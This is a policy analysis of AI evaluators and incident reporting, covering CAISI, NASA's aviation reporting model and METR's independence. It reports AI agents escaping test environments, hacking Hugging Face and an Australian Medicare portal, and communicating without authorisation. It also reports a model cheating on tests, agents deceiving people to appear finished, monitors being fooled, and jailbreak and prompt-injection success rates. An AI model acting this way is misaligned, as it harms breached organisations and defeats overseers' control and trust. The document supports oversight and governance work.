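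The public therefore learns about faults in Chinese models from the US government, and about faults in American models mostly from their developers or the British institute. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, or its smaller staff may have found fewer.

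ABC News also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. There is no visible sign of either yet. CAISSI might help monitor the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact that Trump agreed with AI companies in September, but the administration hasn't said who will monitor it.

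Even without interference, a finding can have no effect. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical facts, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome, and the tests had little influence.

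### What five developers gain and risk

The non-binding agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and both companies kept cooperating after the election. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models before releasing them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. Hindustan Times later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal until the executive order was ready. In July Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all five companies as CAISI's partners, so the deletion apparently didn't end the cooperation.

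A company can get useful testing from such an agreement. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Classified expertise is a less direct benefit of government testing than supporters usually suggest. According to NIST's mission statement, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, though it develops methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The executive order of June 2026 created a separate, classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity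 agency in charge of designing a voluntary testing framework and required them only to consult NIST.

The order lets developers who take part help the government choose which organisations get early access to their models. In return, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with those organisations, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all welcomed the order, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The administration finished the framework at the start of August without disclosing its contents, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

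The main risk for a company is that officials may use what they learn to delay or block a product. The department that runs CAISI also imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. If Transformer is right that the test results had little influence, cooperation didn't cause the restriction, but it didn't protect Anthropic either. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers during the June dispute and called for it to get more resources. This is good evidence that developers will cooperate with a government tester, even when the government is unpredictable. OpenAI cited CAISI's technical skill and existing relationships with companies. It may also have preferred CAISI, a civilian body with no power to stop a release, to the security agencies that wanted a larger role.

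### Defence contracts and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four now have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs almost a year before the contracts, so the timing doesn't suggest that the contracts led them to cooperate. Google and xAI signed ten months after the contracts. A company with a large government customer has an obvious reason to keep officials happy, but there is no public sign that either company's contract and testing agreement were linked.

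Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test. It became public in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that Burns lost his job because of the administration's feud with the company. Financial Express, citing UPI, also links the June export restrictions to the dispute, though Transformer describes them mainly as a response to what the models could do.

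Anthropic seems to have kept cooperating with CAISI despite the dispute. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. CAISI ran Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required Anthropic's help. One comparison can't show whether Anthropic became slower or more guarded in private, but the known damage from the dispute was to CAISI, which lost its director.

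### Scale AI as an outside tester

A small institute can get more testing done by letting a private firm do it. In February 2025, shortly after the change of government, Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, announced that the institute had approved it as its first outside evaluator. Staff from the company and the institute had together developed the test methods, which covered subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding.

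Under the arrangement, a developer of any size could have Scale AI test its model by these methods without waiting for government staff. The developer then chose whether to share the results with the institute. This makes it easier for developers to take part, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose ten companies have their models tested and only the four with the best scores share them. The government then sees four good results and may not know about the other six. A rule that the institute must at least be told which tests took place would have fixed much of this problem with little burden on the companies.

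In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Joint methods limit how far a tester can bias a result, but Meta's rivals might still hesitate to give an unreleased model to a firm it nearly half owns. Kratsios, who now advises the president on AI, was a Scale AI executive before he joined the administration. NIST's publication list appears to contain nothing from the arrangement, so the arrangement's practical value is hard to judge.

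### Testing Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. The first report, on DeepSeek, appeared on 30 September. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

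- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
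- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

It is easy to accuse CAISI of having a political purpose. In the press release, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* drew attention to the label "adversary AI". CAISI was not free to pick its own questions, because the subject was set in the president's plan. Its test of political narratives also covered only one government's propaganda.

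None of this makes the measurements wrong. A model that follows planted instructions endangers its users regardless of who commissioned the test. The cost comparison is less robust, because it depends on which American model CAISI chose and because DeepSeek users can run the model on their own hardware at a different price.

Later reports give better evidence of neutrality, because CAISI published results that few would expect from Lutnick's rhetoric. NIST's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put it level with or slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on several science and mathematics tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, ahead of every American one. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking GLM-5.2 when it acts as an agent, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly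 malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 carefully, in ways that helped the Chinese company. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and its special prompt for mathematics problems, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on political narratives. NIST (2025) did measure them in an earlier evaluation, from December, but used an expanded set of questions and warned readers not to compare the scores with those in the DeepSeek report.

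CAISI still rated GLM-5.2's coding lower than Z.ai did. Z.ai put it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Test in the GLM-5.2 assessment | Available to outsiders | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
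| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| SMT 2025, school mathematics | Yes | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 36 percentage points on PortBench, CAISI's private test, but by only 6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that developers' training data includes public tests or very similar material, which is a good reason for CAISI to keep a test secret. PortBench may also be a harder test that separates strong models more clearly. But Chinese critics could object that the US government's private test is the one that makes American models look best, and outsiders can't rerun it to check the results.

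The comparison of safeguards requires similar caution. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add for the public. That is a fair way to measure what a criminal could do with a downloaded model. It is less informative about Z.ai's own online service, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results.

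On this evidence, CAISI's measurements look sound, but its choice of what to publish looks partisan. It could answer much of that criticism without new law or money by publishing a full report on an American model, since it already runs American models for comparison.

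## Incident reporting: why companies may hesitate to tell a regulator

The British and American institutes learn about faults by testing models. But many of the serious AI failures of 2026 happened during companies' own training and internal tests, and outsiders learn of such failures only if the company or a victim tells them. An incident reporting system collects these accounts so that other developers can avoid the same mistakes.

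Closeness to government seems most likely to deter disclosure in incident reporting, because a company that expects punishment may report late, report little or let its lawyers write the report. A body with no power to punish avoids this problem, but someone still has to hold companies responsible for harm. Since 1976, American aviation has had one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules.

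### Why the aviation regulator gave up its own programme

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew told their company about a dangerous incident. The airline had no channel for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021), and the incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. In spring 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme. An early FAA form offered people protection from discipline if they reported an incident within five days.

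The FAA soon handed the programme to NASA, the space agency, which also does aviation research but can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. NASA's version is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme. The FAA signed the agreement with NASA less than four months after launching its own version, so it was probably acting more on how it expected pilots to react than on experience.

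FAA Safety Briefing (2010), the regulator's magazine, gives the example of a pilot taxiing in the dark who rolls about ten feet past the faded line where aircraft must stop before a runway. The pilot sends NASA a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, screen it within five working days. If the faded line is an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can repaint it. They may also phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy of it, and removes anything that could identify the pilot or anyone else mentioned. It then adds the analysed report to a public database and destroys the original.

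The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report in enforcement, and NASA won't hand it over. Second, the FAA may learn about the mistake in some other way, perhaps from a controller who saw it. It can then still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these are true:

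- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names. The system therefore protects people who describe near misses and honest mistakes, but not people who cause a crash. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality.

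### Two million reports and a flat budget

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By the end of that year the total had passed two million, and NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could mistake for part of an active taxiway.

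The growth in reports is an imperfect measure of trust, because pilots can now file online and airlines can pass on copies of reports from their internal systems. The reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, but their number is weak evidence of how common it is. The total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded aircraft. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties, which probably makes rule violations more common in the database than hazards that break no rule. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based on how many reports mention a problem.

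NASA has no authority to fix the problems reported to it, and it has struggled to keep up with the reports. Linda Connell, who directed the reporting system until 2018, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. At that time, staff reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

The FAA pays for the system, though NASA's briefing suggests that NASA contributes too. So a regulator has spent half a century funding a body that must withhold information from it. This seems to work because funding the system gives the FAA no access to the reports, and because NASA no longer holds the names that an investigator would want. Depending on the regulator has left the system short of staff, but has led to no known loss of confidentiality.

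### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Aviation reports are voluntary, but California and the EU require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's requirement comes from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's comes from its AI Act.

| | US aviation system | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone involved in aviation, voluntarily | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
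| What | Hazards, near misses and mistakes | "Critical safety incidents", such as deaths, injuries or dangerously deceptive model behaviour | Serious incidents and possible fixes |
| To whom | NASA | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How quickly | Within 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
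| Confidentiality | NASA removes names, and the FAA can't use reports in enforcement | Public can't request reports, but officials can share them | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Who can punish | FAA | State attorney general | European Commission, which includes the AI Office |

California's choice of an emergency office to receive reports is a little like the choice of NASA, but it separates reporting from enforcement much less. The office or the attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The attorney general also enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. Companies may redact what they call trade secrets before legislators see a report (CalMatters,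 2025). The law therefore protects a company's secrets from the public and rivals better than it protects the company from officials who might sue it. In the EU, the same institution receives the reports and imposes the fines.

A legal duty gives companies a reason to report incidents, since failing to report can also lead to a fine. That reason is only as strong as the chance of being caught, and it doesn't exist for incidents the law doesn't cover.

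In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a California emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California's SB 53 covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the research organisation GovAI. The lack of a report in California is therefore not evidence that fear of enforcement stops companies from reporting.

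### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Officials later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them into a timeline.

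The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team searched through billions of old runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, so noticing it took up to 54 days. The company reported it at least 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public five days after that, on 24 September.

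Fear of enforcement could explain only the 29-day delay. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email fits that account, because it described in some detail how the agent had got in and what it had read. But a company can send a two-line warning while it investigates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

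There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI delayed because it feared a penalty. It told a government that could prosecute it, when Australia had only proposed a duty to report such incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 18 September). It used a public inbox, which is how security researchers normally report vulnerabilities. This could suggest that OpenAI hoped for little attention, but the simpler explanation is that it treated its own break-in as an ordinary vulnerability.

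The documents also show that the government had reasons to keep quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. A report to a government also doesn't automatically reach the people who could learn from it. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until the ninth day, when a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved it. The staff member pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

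The government's response could discourage other companies from reporting incidents. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The government later accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, reports that ministers will consider both compulsory reporting and a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. A company that has just found an old breach in its logs could reasonably conclude that reporting it would hurt the company. This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that a company withheld a report for this reason.

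### Disclosure during the FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigations can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An internal incident file could count against a company in such a case if it contradicted what the company had told customers about safety.

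The FTC had taken the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. But in October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, including documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which cites Axios for the details. OpenAI's disclosure also led to at least one new investigation of the hack, which California's attorney general announced.

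Disclosures continued after 30 September, which suggests that the threat of enforcement did not quickly silence companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic revealed in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

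One disclosure can't settle the matter, partly because Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that same month, and a company doing that has its own legal reasons not to hide known problems. An investigation can also encourage disclosure, because a company that expects officials to read its files gains little by waiting. Outsiders can't calculate what share of incidents companies disclose, since they don't know how many occur. Some incidents do stay hidden for a while. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about it earlier and, if so, why it said nothing.

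Companies may worry more about someone else exposing an incident than about a fine. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, probed Epoch AI's live website for the answers to an impossible task. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. GovAI also points out that the public learned of several incidents from companies that agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators.

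### Could an AI body copy the aviation system?

GovAI recommends several features that aviation already has. Reporting rules would cover near misses, and governments would pilot "safe harbours", which shield companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. The brief also recommends that the rules cover training, evaluation and internal use, which would close the gap that left the Hugging Face hack outside California's law. It goes further than NASA's system by calling for independent investigation of the most serious incidents. OpenAI allowed outsiders, including METR, to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but on limited terms.

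The aviation rules probably would not work for AI without changes. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a database entry about an agent that filed visa applications would identify Anthropic at once. The aviation rules also do not protect reports that involve a crime. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia, so the same rules might not have protected OpenAI in the Medicare case. The rules require five years without another violation, which would soon exclude any company that runs billions of agent tests. But loosening these conditions could let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report.

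Some of these problems are smaller if the reporter is an employee. Most aviation reports come from individuals, and an engineer who notices a near miss in a training run is in a similar position to the pilot at the faded line. The engineer mainly needs protection from an employer, which is easier to justify than immunity for a company. California already has part of this, since members of the public as well as developers can file confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

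American proposals are moving away from the aviation model. A bill from Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill encourages good-faith reporting and protects sensitive information, but it lets Commerce share reports with law enforcement. Commerce also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The White House has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, Hoefer reports. Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, would then have to describe its failures through a process designed by a Pentagon official.

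A government could fund a more trusted arrangement, as the FAA does, by putting the reports in an agency that can't fine, prosecute or restrict the companies and barring enforcement officials from using them. CAISI has the technical skill, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so it would need a legal barrier between its files and the department's export control officials. Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed because it isn't a regulator, but it would also need a law to keep ministers and prosecutors away from what companies tell it.

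## METR: an evaluator funded by donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that is funded mainly by donations and says it has taken no money from AI companies. It can't fine or prosecute these companies, which already report some incidents to it in confidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors, lists incidents that companies had privately reported among the evidence for METR's largest study of the companies. METR's record is a good test of the claim that donations keep findings free of company influence.

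METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone, based on how long they take a person. METR's *Why donate?* gives the main result, that this length doubled about every seven months over six years. An AI company could use that result in an advertisement, but the same page also mentions a less flattering one from a randomised trial, which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them.

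METR also tests models before release, reviews developers' own risk reports and investigates incidents. It developed an early version of the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers later based the policies behind their risk reports on this idea, so METR has some stake in it working.

### From one parent organisation to $71 million

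Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. The newsletter writer SE Gyges writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center. METR became a separate nonprofit in late 2023.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, published in October 2024, the group raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million. The group includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and it also chose projects on methane and the Great Barrier Reef that year. These donors are not AI safety specialists, so their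 support makes METR less dependent on a single circle of funders. But the money still has some connection to the AI industry, because the Gates and Scott fortunes came from Microsoft and Amazon, which both have large interests in AI.

On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates* page. That is more than four times its share of the Audacious money, and about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees. These commitments are promises to pay, possibly over several years, so the figure is not an annual budget.

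METR's main shortage is now of researchers. In an earlier fundraising appeal, apparently from 2025, METR said that lack of money was limiting its hiring. By 2026 Barnes was saying that the problem was talent, even though METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is more than twice the maximum for staff below the senior leaders at Britain's AI Security Institute, so donors can evidently pay for salaries that a civil service can't.

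METR names many of its supporters on its website without saying how much each gave. They include:

- foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts
- pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine money from several donors
- individuals, including some from the trading firm Jane Street
- the UK AI Security Institute

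Without the donation amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether METR could afford to lose its largest donor. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The companies it studies give it free use of their models.

| Source | What METR receives | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and individuals | Most of its money | Some donors may want alarming results, and some may hold shares in AI companies |
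| UK AI Security Institute | A grant | METR may have to judge the institute's mistakes |
| European AI Office | Fees for technical advice | The office enforces rules on companies that METR tests |
| AI companies | Access to models and free use of them | They are the subject of the findings |

The British institute that gave METR a grant wants it to review the institute's July testing incident, so METR would be reviewing one of its own funders. METR avoids this situation with companies by refusing their money.

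Donors who worry about AI catastrophes may also prefer an evaluator that finds danger. METR's mission is to warn of such catastrophes, and its updates to donors emphasise the importance of its work. If donors' preferences strongly influenced METR, its reports should tend to be alarming. But in both May and November 2026, METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was low.

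### Why METR stopped taking employees' donations

METR used to accept money from people who worked at AI companies. In its earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed these gifts among its "conflicting incentives". It now can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, a ban that Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* described in September 2026.

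The words "at the direction of" close a loophole. Without them, a wealthy engineer could put shares into a charitable fund, which would then legally own them, and advise the fund to give the proceeds to METR.

METR doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it changed the rule, so the reasons given here are guesses from the circumstances. One likely reason is that the old limit was very loose. With annual funding of $20 million, METR could have taken almost $10 million from people whose shares might lose value after a harsh report. The risk also grew as the companies did, because an ordinary employee's shares could become worth enough to fund a whole research team. METR had also raised enough from other donors to afford the ban.

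METR's present rule still has gaps. The ban, as worded, covers current employees but doesn't mention former employees, outside investors or foundations whose wealth depends on AI shares.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious study of companies is the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It examined the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm while working inside an AI developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. They also let it read the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and gave it non-public information, such as how their staff used agents.

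The study considered means, motive and opportunity. To learn what agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

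METR looked for evidence of motive by collecting incidents and rating each one by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had deceived people. Agents given hard tasks routinely did both to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

Models' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore judged that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

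METR's main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

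This conclusion was about AI companies in general, so it doesn't show which of the four had the weakest defences. It was neither an endorsement of the companies nor a finding that they had lost control. The findings also don't cover companies that didn't take part, such as xAI, although METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free model use.

The four companies had some control over what the public saw. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and each could then approve which non-public evidence would appear publicly, according to METR's announcement as copied in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Suppose a company's monitors caught nine staged attacks and missed a tenth that exposed a serious weakness. The company might have a good security reason to withhold the tenth, but it might also prefer to publish only the nine successes.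 METR would know about all ten when it reached its conclusion, but readers would have to trust that it had accounted for the missing one.

METR wants to repeat such assessments regularly, and considers them more promising than checking one model at a time when a company releases it. Regular assessments could catch dangers in models that a company uses internally for months. But each round requires the companies' consent, because METR has no legal right of access. Repeating the assessments therefore gives METR a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if donors cover all its funding.

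### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports, starting in October 2025. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could read the text that Anthropic withheld from the public.

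The best evidence of METR's independence is its review, published on 8 May 2026, of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it had too few participants, questions that were too coarse and a framing that could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that would move a result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people. METR found a gap in the argument too, because a model could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the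 danger, long before it could do all of that research alone.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have reported only its agreement, but METR also told readers that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk was very low.

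METR published two versions of this review. It first assessed the report as Anthropic had sent it, then updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This suggests that Anthropic was prepared to revise the report in response. METR recommended reading the original version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. Because METR published both versions, readers could see what it had objected to even if Anthropic corrected the report.

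METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered an August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold by then.

The review also stated the publication terms, which the AI Security Institute has not done for its own agreements. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. These terms protect secrets and make it harder to hide an inconvenient finding behind a redaction, though readers still can't check the removed evidence.

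Anthropic continued to give METR access after the May review. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and for the November review it received a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. By contrast, Northfield, the hypothetical evaluator, lost access after a critical report. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in both reviews. The relationship would face a harder test if METR found the risk high just as Anthropic was about to release a profitable model.

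### The unpaid investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. It investigated the Hugging Face hack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and that hundreds eventually joined an attack lasting several days. METR separately found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information.

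METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it counts the Hugging Face investigation among them. A consultancy hired by OpenAI might have worried about its next contract. METR had no fee to lose, but OpenAI still held the evidence. METR called its investigation "brief". Readers can compare it with the standard METR had set out in July, which described what a thorough outside investigation of this kind should answer and what access it might need.

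METR's president, Chris Painter, later discussed the incident and similar patterns across the industry in written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which had revealed several new weaknesses. OpenAI had therefore kept working with METR after an investigation that brought the company a lot of bad publicity.

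### Gyges's case against METR

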